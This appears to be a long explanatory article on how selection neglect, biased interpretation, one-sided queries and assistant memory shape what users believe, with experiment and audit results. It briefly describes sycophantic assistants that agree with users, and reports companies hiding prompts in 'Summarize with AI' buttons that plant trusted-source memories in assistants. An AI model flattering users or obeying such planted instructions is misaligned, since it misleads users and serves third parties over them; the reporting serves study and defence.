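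Almost 80 per cent of participants could say what numbers above or below 100 average when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. He thinks the missing numbers never came to mind. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source did not show cut the median neglect score from 0.5 to 0.1, although the mean fell only to 0.3. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though correcting for the missing ones was just as easy. Many participants also ignored missing numbers that the computer had held back at random, where the selection was not biased. Telling people the right answer after each of several practice rounds made no visible difference.

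The result held when the main condition was rerun with 75 new participants, whose average score was again 0.5. The working paper, *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), reports earlier experiments that used a similar task with fifteen draws and found the same split between people who correct for missing evidence and people who don't. One economist ran all of these experiments, but other teams have found neglect with different tasks. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other investors' outcomes.

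In a Spanish experiment reported in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022), each participant was given a virtual urn in which 10, 40 or 60 per cent of the balls were red, each share being equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed all the red ones, but each blue ball had only a 10 per cent chance of being shown. Participants then guessed the share of red balls in the urn. The three groups of 62 people differed only in what they knew about how the computer chose which balls to show.

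| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60% red (true frequency: about 33%) |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were missing, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about missing draws | 56.6% |

In the urn task, people who knew the exact selection rule corrected for it, whereas Enke's participants often failed to. This is probably because the urn task was simpler, with three possible answers and one colour to consider, and Enke had already found that neglect grows with the amount of arithmetic. So people can correct for selection if they know the rule and have attention to spare. Someone reading an assistant's summary of eight web pages doesn't know the selection rule and has much else to think about.

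Her position is closest to the middle row of the table, where the results suggest that a general warning may not be enough. Those participants knew that draws were missing, yet they guessed high almost as often as people who did not know this. They were also as confident as the group that knew the exact rule. Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, even though many participants were seeing almost entirely red samples and knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red. López-Pérez and colleagues found that more reflective participants took the sample at face value more consistently when the rule was vague.

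### Misreading the evidence that does arrive

Someone who receives all the evidence may still misread part of it. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) provides the standard model of this. A question has two possible answers, and a reader who starts undecided receives a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the true answer with probability θ (theta), which is above one half. Once she leans towards an answer, she misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. She does not know she does this, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she has read.

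Suppose Ines had started undecided about seed oils and misreads half of all contrary items. Suppose also that the reliability of the facts, θ, is 0.6, as in the simulations of sycophantic assistants. Here is one possible run of five items.

| Item | Points to | She reads it as | Her confidence in harm | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm | Harm | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | No harm | Harm | 69% | 50% |
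| 3 | Harm | Harm | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | No harm | No harm | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | No harm | Harm | 77% | 40% |

Three of the five items count against harm, and she finishes 77 per cent sure of it. More evidence may not rescue her. If the oils are in fact harmless, she registers a contrary item only when the item is contrary, which has probability θ, and she reads it correctly, which has probability 1 − *q*. When θ × (1 − *q*) is below one half, most of what she registers supports the falsehood for as long as she leans that way. Rearranging gives the condition under which a belief can settle permanently on the wrong answer:

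*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When θ is 0.6, a reader who misreads more than one sixth of contrary items can end up certain of the falsehood. With much clearer evidence, at θ = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 44 per cent. Readers below the threshold all reach the truth eventually. Readers above it may still do so, because early signals may lead them towards the truth. A reader who misreads half of the contrary items at θ = 0.6 has about a one in three chance of ending up certain of the falsehood.

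Rabin and Schrag also show that the answer such a reader favours may be more likely wrong than right. Suppose Ines reads three items as showing harm and then two as showing none, which leaves her 60 per cent confident of harm. An observer who knows her habit can count the first item in full, because she was undecided when she read it, and the last two in full, because she misreads items only in favour of what she already believes. The second and third may be contrary items that she misread, so each multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.14 instead of 1.5. The observer is therefore only about 47 per cent confident of harm.

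The model uses the same *q* for every signal, which is a strong simplification, because a vague anecdote is much easier to interpret to fit an existing belief than a trial with a clear result. In an experiment on trust in financial advisers, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found roughly this behaviour when signals were unclear. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory use ambiguous signals to confirm what they already think.

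People can also skew the evidence without misreading any of it, by ignoring the weak parts. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) gives the example of some maternity nurses who believe that a full moon brings more births. A frantic night under a full moon is striking, while each quiet full moon, or busy night without one, is only weak evidence against the idea. Ignoring weak evidence serves a nurse with limited attention well on most questions, but here the evidence that remains supports the moon theory whether or not it is true. Her own filtering misleads her unless she knows how it works and can allow for it, like the informed user of a selective assistant.

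Sobkowicz (2017), in *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases*, simulated what happens when such filtering goes on for a long time. Three groups of 1,000 simulated people hold opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, and a truthful source keeps sending them information centred on 0.6. Each person's belief is a spread of probability over the scale, and each update follows the rule

new belief ∝ old belief × information × [*f* × old belief + (1 − *f*) × flat line]

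The term in brackets is the filter, and *f* is its strength. At *f* = 0 this term is flat, so the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. At *f* = 1 people multiply in their old belief a second time, as though it were new evidence. At that strength, their beliefs narrowed to a point within ten steps, and the groups stayed about where they had started. At *f* = 0.2, the group furthest from the truth moved only part of the way towards it. The groups came close to agreement only when *f* was about 0.02 or lower.

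These simulated people could not learn because their beliefs had become too narrow to respond to new information. When Sobkowicz let them regain some of their original uncertainty between updates, all the groups could converge on the truth despite a strong filter, in the fastest cases within a few hundred steps. He doubts that real people have even a few hundred significant encounters with new information on a subject. The simulation contains no data about real readers, so it cannot show how strong their filters are. But it applies equally to an external filter, and he points out that search results ordered by a user's known preferences can act much like confirmation bias.

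### Trusting a source because it agrees

Ines may also read a contrary article correctly and decide that its publisher is no good. This need not be prejudice. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that seed oils are harmful when she comes across an unfamiliar newsletter. She thinks it equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, which is right half of the time. The newsletter reports that the oils are harmful. By her lights, a good newsletter would report this with probability

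0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a poor one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule raises her confidence that the newsletter is good from 50 per cent to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or 60 per cent. Had it reported no harm, a good newsletter would have done so with probability 0.26, and her confidence would have fallen to 34 per cent. She has learned nothing about its methods or its staff. A reader who was undecided about seed oils would have stayed at 50 per cent either way.

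Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, base a theory of the news business on this inference. If readers judge an outlet's quality partly by whether it agrees with them, an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to lean towards what its readers already believe. Slant can then arise even if readers don't want their views confirmed and reporters have no agenda, as a summary of the work in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out. The same reasoning should apply to an assistant whose developer trains it on users' ratings, even if every user sincerely rates answers for accuracy.

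Trust in a source and belief in its claims rise together. After three reports of harm from the same newsletter, Ines is 82 per cent sure that the newsletter is good and 96 per cent sure that the oils are harmful. *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a learner's confidence in a favourable view of a source rises from 60 per cent to 86, 96 and then 99 per cent over successive instalments. In the model, this can happen even when later instalments only repeat earlier ones. An ideal reasoner would not count a repeat as new evidence, but a person who sees the same claim on a news channel all day might.

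Sound updating about sources does not lock in a belief by itself. If a second unfamiliar newsletter, as credible at first sight as the other, published three independent reports of no harm, Ines would return to exactly 80 per cent, whichever newsletter she read first. Her belief locks in only if the second newsletter stops reaching her, and her trust in the first makes that more likely.

A personalised ranking can show her more of what she already trusts. If the affinities in the earlier scoring formula match her trust, the first newsletter gets 0.82 and the unread one 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, that difference adds almost 0.1 to the first newsletter's score, enough to rank it above a noticeably more relevant page. She then sees it and clicks on it more often, which can lead the system to raise its estimate again. Those clicks are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because they come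 partly from the opinion she held before she had read a word of the newsletter. If she then takes its high position as a sign that it is reliable, she is counting her own opinion twice.

### Is any of this irrational?

Several researchers now argue that good reasoners would often keep a belief despite contrary evidence, or disagree more after reading the same material. Psychologists long treated both as failures of reasoning.

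*Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (Brody, 2022) gives the clearest example of how false beliefs persist. It models decision makers who receive a steady flow of noisy but honest information and update perfectly. Those who start out 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer have hardly moved after two years. Calculating from the model, a typical one is still about 97 per cent sure by then and reaches even odds only after about nine years. Someone who starts at 80 per cent needs less than three. These times depend on how fast information arrives, so only the comparison carries over to real life. Still, failing to change your mind after one good counterargument does not prove that you are irrational.

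Opposite reactions to the same evidence can also be reasonable. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that Bayes' rule can produce such reactions when two people differ about something else that bears on the evidence. Suppose Ines thinks the oil industry pays for reassuring reviews mostly when there is harm to hide. She gives such a review a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the oils are harmful and 50 per cent if they are not, so reading it multiplies her odds on harm by 1.2. Her dietitian friend puts the chances at 10 and 50 per cent, so reading it divides the friend's odds by five. Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), arguing that when evidence is ambiguous, so that people cannot be sure how they ought to respond to it, reasonable people's beliefs can move apart in directions they could have predicted.

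*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing sources that agree with you can be rational. In its model, an undecided person makes the fewest expected errors by consulting a neutral source, and the best source moves closer to her own view as she becomes more confident. The proof uses the probability rules of quantum theory, where two observations need not have a joint probability, and whether newspapers or websites resemble that is an open question. The model also assumes that she knows exactly how each source leans and uses this knowledge when she interprets its reports.

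Critics have the stronger case on that last assumption, because people can update coherently and still have a false picture of how the evidence reached them. In Brody's own model, when someone adds a strong enough bias to the information without the decision makers knowing, they all reach the wrong answer even though they update flawlessly. Most of the harm disappears if they know how such biases are distributed, even if they cannot tell which items are affected. His tenacious but correctly informed decision makers eventually learn, and two who start far apart move closer on average, though the gap can widen for years when information is scarce. When a bias goes undetected, however, more information makes things worse.

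The experiments suggest that neglecting unseen evidence is irrational for some people but can be rational for others. López-Pérez and colleagues regard neglect in their vaguer conditions as compatible with full Bayesian rationality if participants assume that the sample is random. Enke's participants did not have that excuse, because they knew the selection rule, and they lost money by ignoring it. Their expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group. Most users of assistants do have the excuse, since nobody has told them how the system picks its sources. It is therefore unhelpful to call them irrational, or to call them rational if that implies their confidence is well founded.

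### When familiar sources deserve trust

Asher and Hunter accept that keeping to a few sources is a sensible way to spend limited time. This is safest when readers trust those sources for some reason other than agreeing with them. Suppose Ines had checked ten of the newsletter's reports against events, such as whether a product recall happened, and nine had been right. On the same assumptions as before, she should be about 98 per cent sure that the newsletter is a good one, and so should someone with the opposite opinion of seed oils. Gentzkow and Shapiro accordingly predict less slant where consumers get independent evidence of the truth. Claims about the long-run effects of diet are hard to check this way, because readers cannot quickly find out who was right.

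Relying on a familiar source is also fairly safe when the reader knows its slant, because a newspaper's report is especially informative when it goes against the paper's usual line. It is safer if the reader still sees other sources and trusts them enough to be persuaded by them. But even well-earned trust has limits, since a source's good record on recipes is little evidence that it is reliable on heart disease.

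## Do people's own questions bring back what they already believe?

Because Ines writes the questions, she could get one-sided evidence even from a search tool that had no data about her and treated all sources alike. A search for "seed oil dangers" returns different pages from a search for "seed oils and health". Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, a podcast about research on this problem, describes query wording as a third way people see only part of the available information, alongside the filter bubble and the echo chamber. In experiments, one-sided wording clearly changes what people believe after a search. But most of the search terms people write are neutral, so wording has a much smaller effect in an ordinary search.

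### Testing a hunch by looking for hits

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much one-sided questioning comes from a general habit they call the positive test strategy, rather than from a wish to be proved right. People test a hypothesis by examining cases where it predicts that something will happen, or cases where the thing has already happened. They may do this even when they are quite willing to be wrong.

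The habit of checking cases one expects to fit a belief is often efficient. Suppose a man suspects that certain foods give him headaches. Of the 100 foods he eats, ten do, and he has a list of ten suspects, six of them right. If he eats a food on the list, there is a 40 per cent chance that no headache follows and he discovers a mistake. If he eats one of the 90 foods off the list, the chance of discovering a mistake is about 4 per cent, because only four of them cause headaches. Eating a food on the list is therefore nine times as likely to show him that he is wrong.

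Klayman and Ha derive the general rule. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

chance that a positive test exposes an error ≈ (1 − *p*)/*p* × chance that a negative test does

where a negative test means examining a case that the hypothesis rules out. Positive tests do better whenever *p* is below one half. Klayman and Ha think this covers most of what people try to explain, such as who develops schizophrenia.

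The strategy misleads people when their hypothesis is too narrow. In one of Klayman and Ha's examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to advertise, when in fact any visual medium would work. Every commercial succeeds, and the manufacturer never finds out about magazines. (Batista and Griffiths based their experiment on a number-rule puzzle of this kind.)

Positive testing also misleads people when a question would get the same answer whether or not the hypothesis is true. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that, so the interviewer learns very little. Asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, but it is a good one because introverts and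 extroverts answer it differently.

Web searches often have this second fault. The headache test can fail because a suspected food may do nothing, but a search for "seed oil dangers" hardly ever fails, because somebody has written about the dangers of almost every food, including the harmless ones. Ines therefore learns little from finding such pages, although she could learn something from their quality. Batista and Griffiths attribute the bias to the interaction between the strategy and its environment. The same habit that works well for headaches is unreliable with a tool that returns whatever matches the query.

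### How far search terms lean

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how people's beliefs affect their search terms and how those terms affect their later beliefs. First, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote Google search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term, for example from 1 (caffeine's health risks) to 7 (its health benefits). Any term rated off the midpoint counted as leaning to one side.

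Next, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people a one-sided term to search on Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Another 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to the same kind of term. The last two columns below show the final gap between the two sides' average beliefs, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Terms that leaned | Correlation of term with prior belief | Gap after Google search | Gap after ChatGPT answer |
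|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | Unclear |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

On every topic, people's search terms tended to lean towards what they already believed, but most terms did not lean either way. A correlation of 0.13 means that prior belief accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in wording. The correlation rose to 0.34, or about 12 per cent of the variation, when 713 other people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Everyday searches look similar to those in the experiment. Of 73 caffeine-related terms that people often type into Google, 26 per cent leaned one way or the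 other.

Leung and Urminsky also report a much higher figure, a correlation of 0.53, from the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election. The larger a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases about Biden. This correlation is between state averages, which usually correlate more strongly than data on individuals, so it doesn't mean that any one voter's wording was that predictable.

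Few people seem to have worded their searches to confirm what they already believed. Only 8 per cent of the food-and-drink group gave that as their reason, and the correlation was still 0.31 when they were excluded. People may not know their own motives, or may not admit to them. Still, we would expect this result if people were using a positive test strategy, which they can do without wanting to be right.

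### What a one-sided term does to a belief

Because Leung and Urminsky assigned the search terms at random, the groups should have started with about the same beliefs, and any later differences should come from the searches. People then rated how healthy caffeine is on a seven-point scale. Those who searched for its benefits gave an average rating of 5.06, those who searched for its risks 3.51, and those who searched for both 4.43.

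An assigned search term might also hint at the answer the researchers want. To check this, they showed 251 people identical results but told them the results came from different searches. Beliefs did not differ, so the effect came from the pages rather than the search term itself.

In another version, 674 people typed their own search terms about a food or drink of their choice into what they thought was an ordinary search engine. It secretly replaced each term with the item's name plus "health benefits" or "health risks". Beliefs again followed the results, averaging 4.30 in the benefits group and 3.62 in the risks group. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that the results were one-sided.

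Some of these gaps are reasonable, because someone who reads about three benefits of coffee she had never heard of should think somewhat better of it. But the people with assigned terms knew they had searched for only one side, and a reader who allowed for that would have changed her opinion less. This looks like the selection neglect that Enke found, and here people could see the selection rule in their search terms.

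The ChatGPT answers did mention the other side. For instance, the one about caffeine's benefits warned that too much can cause insomnia and an upset stomach. The two groups still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. For caffeine, the paper prints a gap of 0.1, which is probably a misprint, since so small a gap could not reach the reported significance with about 200 people. A warning at the end of a list of benefits evidently does not have the same effect as a balanced answer. The gap on nuclear energy was much smaller than with Google and the gap on crime was larger, but the studies had different participants, so it is hard to conclude much from either difference. Participants only read a finished answer and could not ask ChatGPT follow-up questions.

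What people searched for affected at least one small real decision. Leung and Urminsky had 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home, with or without caffeine. Fifty-two per cent of those who searched for benefits took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who searched for risks. The students chose straight after searching, so the study did not measure how long the effect lasts.

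### When people use their own words

All these experiments used fully one-sided search terms, which most people do not write. A further study of 751 people came closer to ordinary searching. Participants rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and the other half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated their beliefs again.

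Among people who searched in their own words, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference after it. Among those who used the broad term, it predicted a 0.55-point difference. Prior beliefs therefore persisted slightly more when people chose the wording, but they mostly persisted in both groups. In the first group, the direction of the search term accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7 per cent.

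Factors other than wording mostly kept these beliefs in place. Good sense is presumably one of them, and misreading contrary evidence may also contribute. The 7 per cent figure is for a single search on a subject where Leung and Urminsky expected people to be open to persuasion. They test broader results as a remedy in their remaining studies, but think these would help less on politically polarised topics, where people resist what they read. The effect of wording could build up over many searches if each answer also shaped the next question.

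### From a search box to a conversation

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people ask more one-sided questions when they search by chatting. In their first study, 115 Americans researched a disputed policy question about health care, student debt or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Each person made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay. Forty used a conventional search tool, and 75 used an assistant built on GPT-4, which gave about half of them links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

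For the second study, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave each an assistant that either agreed or disagreed with the opinion the person had stated at the start. Each assistant was instructed to favour one side and retrieved only neutral documents and documents from that side. The comparison group was the 75 people who had used the neutral assistant in the first study, for a total of 223 people.

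In the table, "net" means the share that supported the person's existing opinion minus the share that opposed it. For the last two rows, participants used five-point scales to rate two new articles, one on their own side and one on the other.

| | Web search (40 people) | Neutral assistant (75) | Agreeing assistant (73) | Disagreeing assistant (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net supporting queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
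| Shift further towards own side, on a six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Net supporting sentences in essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with own side's article | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
| Extra trust in own side's article | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.93 |

Users of the neutral assistant asked more one-sided questions than users of web search. The difference was statistically significant but modest. At about 3.5 queries a person, 15.6 per cent is roughly one surplus supporting question for every two people. Their opinions did not shift and their essays were no more one-sided, perhaps because a neutral assistant with balanced documents gave fairly balanced answers whatever they asked. However, they sided more strongly with the article they already agreed with, which is odd since their opinions had not shifted. That result comes from groups of about 40 and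 needs repeating. Adding source links made little difference, and people clicked on fewer than one per session.

Chat may invite opinions because it feels like talking to someone. Sharma and colleagues found that people wrote longer and more expressive queries to the assistant than to the web tool, and one complained to it at length about greedy colleges. But the web tool matched words by how they sound, while the assistant matched by meaning, so web users may have kept to plain keywords because those worked best. Web users could also be selective when choosing which links to open, so some of the bias that shows up in chat users' questions may show up in web users' clicks. On average, web users opened 4.5 links to articles on their own side and 3.3 to articles on the other.

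The agreeing assistant had a much larger effect on what people asked, with net supporting queries nearly three times as high as for the neutral one. Some of this effect probably came from people accepting an invitation. One wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please," and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. These participants voiced their view more often after an agreeable answer, although their opinions had barely changed. That would make them more like the stubborn user, who is easier to mislead, than the users in the simulations of sycophantic assistants.

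The shift in opinion is the weakest part of the evidence. The 0.27-point shift narrowly missed statistical significance against the neutral group (*p* = 0.053). It also did not differ significantly from the shift in the disagreeing group, which is the fairer comparison because Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned the same recruits to either the agreeing or the disagreeing group. Users noticed the disagreeing assistant's slant, but users of the agreeing assistant did not rate it as significantly more biased than users of the neutral one did. Disagreement led to more balanced essays, but it did not make people's questions less one-sided than the neutral assistant did.

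### Newer assistants

These experiments used GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody seems to have repeated them directly on the assistants of 2025 or 2026. Query rewriting matters here because it can remove the user's slant before the search begins. Leung and Urminsky saw this in an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing, which turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do this consistently, and they found the caffeine effect again in a study with 296 people. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek differ in when they search and how they form their queries. The choice of product therefore probably affects how much of a user's slant reaches the search.

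*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) uses an essay task inspired by Sharma and colleagues to compare ways of presenting sources. All its participants used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chat still leads people to ask more one-sided questions than web search does.

The closest study to a follow-up is *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), an eight-day experiment in which participants learned about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries switched off. About 33 per cent of the ChatGPT group's diary entries described starting with a narrow question, compared with 4 per cent of the Google group's. A narrow question was specific or personal, such as one that included the participant's height and weight, and did not necessarily favour any side. A broad question could also get a narrow answer, as when one participant asked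 how much of each macronutrient people should eat and got a personal guide because ChatGPT had saved their details from the day before. The Google group described checking information 31 times, compared with seven for the ChatGPT group. But only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating their diary counts as measurements.

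People's searches can narrow even when no disputed belief is involved. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment on finding live events. People who searched by chat looked at an average of 1.10 of the three available categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), while people who used ordinary filters looked at 1.87. The paper's explanation is that chat users ask for what they believe the catalogue contains, so the results reflect that belief. A list of filters would have reminded them of the other categories.

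On factual questions, though, chatbots do not seem to leave people worse informed than web search does. In randomised trials with 2,858 participants, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found that people learned as much about political issues from a chatbot as from their own web searches (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this was true even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey also found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google in what Americans learned about crime rates and vaccine safety, or in how confident they were afterwards (*AI chatbots and political learning*).

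Leung and Urminsky found that the wording of a question affects both chat and search, so equal results from the two tools do not show that wording is harmless. But in the trials that the UK AI Security Institute describes, people who used either tool came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. The questions they chose must have brought back at least some evidence against what they had believed.

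## Does what an assistant remembers about a user change its sources and its answers?

A stored memory can bring a user's opinion into a question that she worded neutrally. If Ines asks how seed oils affect the heart, the model may also receive a note that she is cutting them out. She probably never asked for that note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. Users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). The system had created the rest automatically, and they covered people's goals and beliefs as well as plain facts.

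When that article appeared in April 2026, nobody had directly tested how personalisation affects the news sources an assistant presents. An audit published in October tested this. Researchers know more about how memory affects the content of answers. It often makes models more agreeable, though not all of them.

### Ten fixed search results

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. The questions covered the elections' consequences, the likelihood of fraud, how voters could stay informed, recent stories about one Senate candidate, and which party would win the Senate. Each model ran inside an open-source harness, software that connects a model to tools such as search and supplies its instructions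 and memories.

For each question, Hagar prepared ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, as rated by the company AllSides. The tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The search tool returned the same ten articles whatever search terms the model used, and the model could open any of them to read more.

In a commercial product, a memory might influence the search queries, the ranking of the results or the model's choice among them, and the citations alone would not show which. If the search results are fixed, the memory can influence only the model's choice among them, which is otherwise the hardest step to inspect.

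Hagar gave each model either no memory or one of nine short memories, with no instructions on how to use it. He ran every combination of model, memory and question ten times, for 3,000 trials. He changed the order of the articles between repetitions but kept it the same across memory conditions, so each answer with a memory could be compared with one produced under the same conditions without a memory.

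| Memory | What Hagar measured | Average change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes to read a named left-leaning publisher | That publisher among the first three citations | +33 percentage points |
| Likes to read a named centrist publisher | Same | +33 points |
| Likes to read a named right-leaning publisher | Same | +39 points |
| Identifies as a Republican | Balance of the first three citations | +0.125 (rightward) |
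| Identifies as a Democrat | Same | −0.035 (uncertain) |
| Works as a college professor | Same | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Works as a real estate broker | Same | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | Same | +0.123 (rightward) |
| | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | All of these measures | No detectable change |

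Remembering that the user liked a particular publisher had by far the clearest effect. The OpenAI models cited only about three of the ten articles, so the memory often led them to cite an article they would otherwise have left out. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher, the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose from 8 to 58 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, and from 24 to 78 per cent for both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The Claude models cited about seven articles, usually including the preferred publisher's even without the memory, so the memory mostly moved that article up the list. The effect was weakest for Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, where the 12-point rise was not statistically significant.

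In the personalised score worked through earlier, somebody had to add a term for the user's taste and choose its weight. Hagar's harness had no such term, but a single sentence was enough to produce a similar effect. A developer could therefore keep personal data out of the ranking and still get personalised citations.

The remembered sentence also may not reflect the user's own taste. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies embedding hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Hagar did not test planted memories, but one that named a trusted publisher would look much like the ones he tested.

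### The balance score and the left-leaning baseline

To measure political slant, Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

One article from each side and one from the centre give a score of 0, while two from the left and one from the centre give −0.67. Misinformation articles count towards neither side. Each set of results had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, so a model that ignored slant would average about 0. Without any memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models may favour left-leaning publishers, or the left-leaning articles may have answered these five questions better. The audit cannot distinguish these explanations because Hagar did not swap publishers' names between articles.

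Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score of a three-article list by 0.67, so the Republican memory's effect of 0.125 equals about one such replacement in every five answers. Because the baseline leaned left, this shift brought the citations closer to an even balance. GPT-6.1 Sol moved furthest, by 0.24, but still leaned left at about −0.12. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shifted significantly when models were considered individually.

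The Democratic memory moved citations slightly left, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.072 to 0.002, so the true effect may be zero. Measured against the houseplant memory instead of no memory, the shift was −0.052 and its interval excluded zero. Hagar suggests that citations had less room to move left because they already leaned that way, though even −0.36 is far from the minimum of −1. If both estimates are right, a Republican and a Democrat who asked the same questions would get lists that differ by one replaced article in about every four answers.

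Hagar included the two occupations to see whether models would guess a user's politics from her job, since professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in the United States and estate agents among the most Republican. He found no sign that the models did this, and the estimate for estate agents was small and in the opposite direction from what such guessing would produce.

### Distrust and the misinformation articles

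The distrust memory moved citations rightward about as much as the Republican one. It also raised citation of the misinformation articles, but mostly in one model. The average rise was 6.3 points, or 19 extra answers out of 300. Opus 5.5 accounts for 15 of them, as its rate rose from 24 to 54 per cent. Fable 5.1 rose from 6 to 20 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 20, but neither change was significant. The OpenAI models never cited these articles under any memory.

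Hagar's count includes answers that cited an article to criticise it. If a model knows that someone is developing a theory about election fraud, a good answer could show her a well-known version of that theory and explain what is wrong with it. The articles also rarely appeared among the first three citations. When Hagar reanalysed the results for the three Claude models with a different statistical method, the estimated rise was 6.5 points, but the interval included zero.

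The memory also combines two facts, distrust of the media and an interest in problems with the election, so either could have caused the changes. Results for single models are much less dependable than the averages across six models. Telling Opus 5.5 about the houseplant moved its citations rightward by 0.133, not much less than the 0.173 for distrust. With dozens of comparisons, one or two shifts of that size will occur by chance. The averages for publisher preference, Republican identity and distrust kept their direction whichever question Hagar left out.

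### A study that found almost no effect

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, found that user profiles barely changed the sources that assistants cited. They tested personalisation as one possible influence in a study of how easily an attacker could plant content that assistants would cite. They collected 3,861 answers by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with live web search, about the positions of five US and eight Japanese political parties. Each model answered each question for three user profiles: a neutral user who knew nothing about politics, a knowledgeable progressive and a knowledgeable conservative.

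They sorted the cited pages by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. The categories ran from social platforms and self-owned sites, through news media, to universities and governments, with separate categories for the parties' own sites. The mix was nearly identical for all three profiles. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was about 0.02 between profile and source category in both countries. Between model and source category, it was 0.33 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan.

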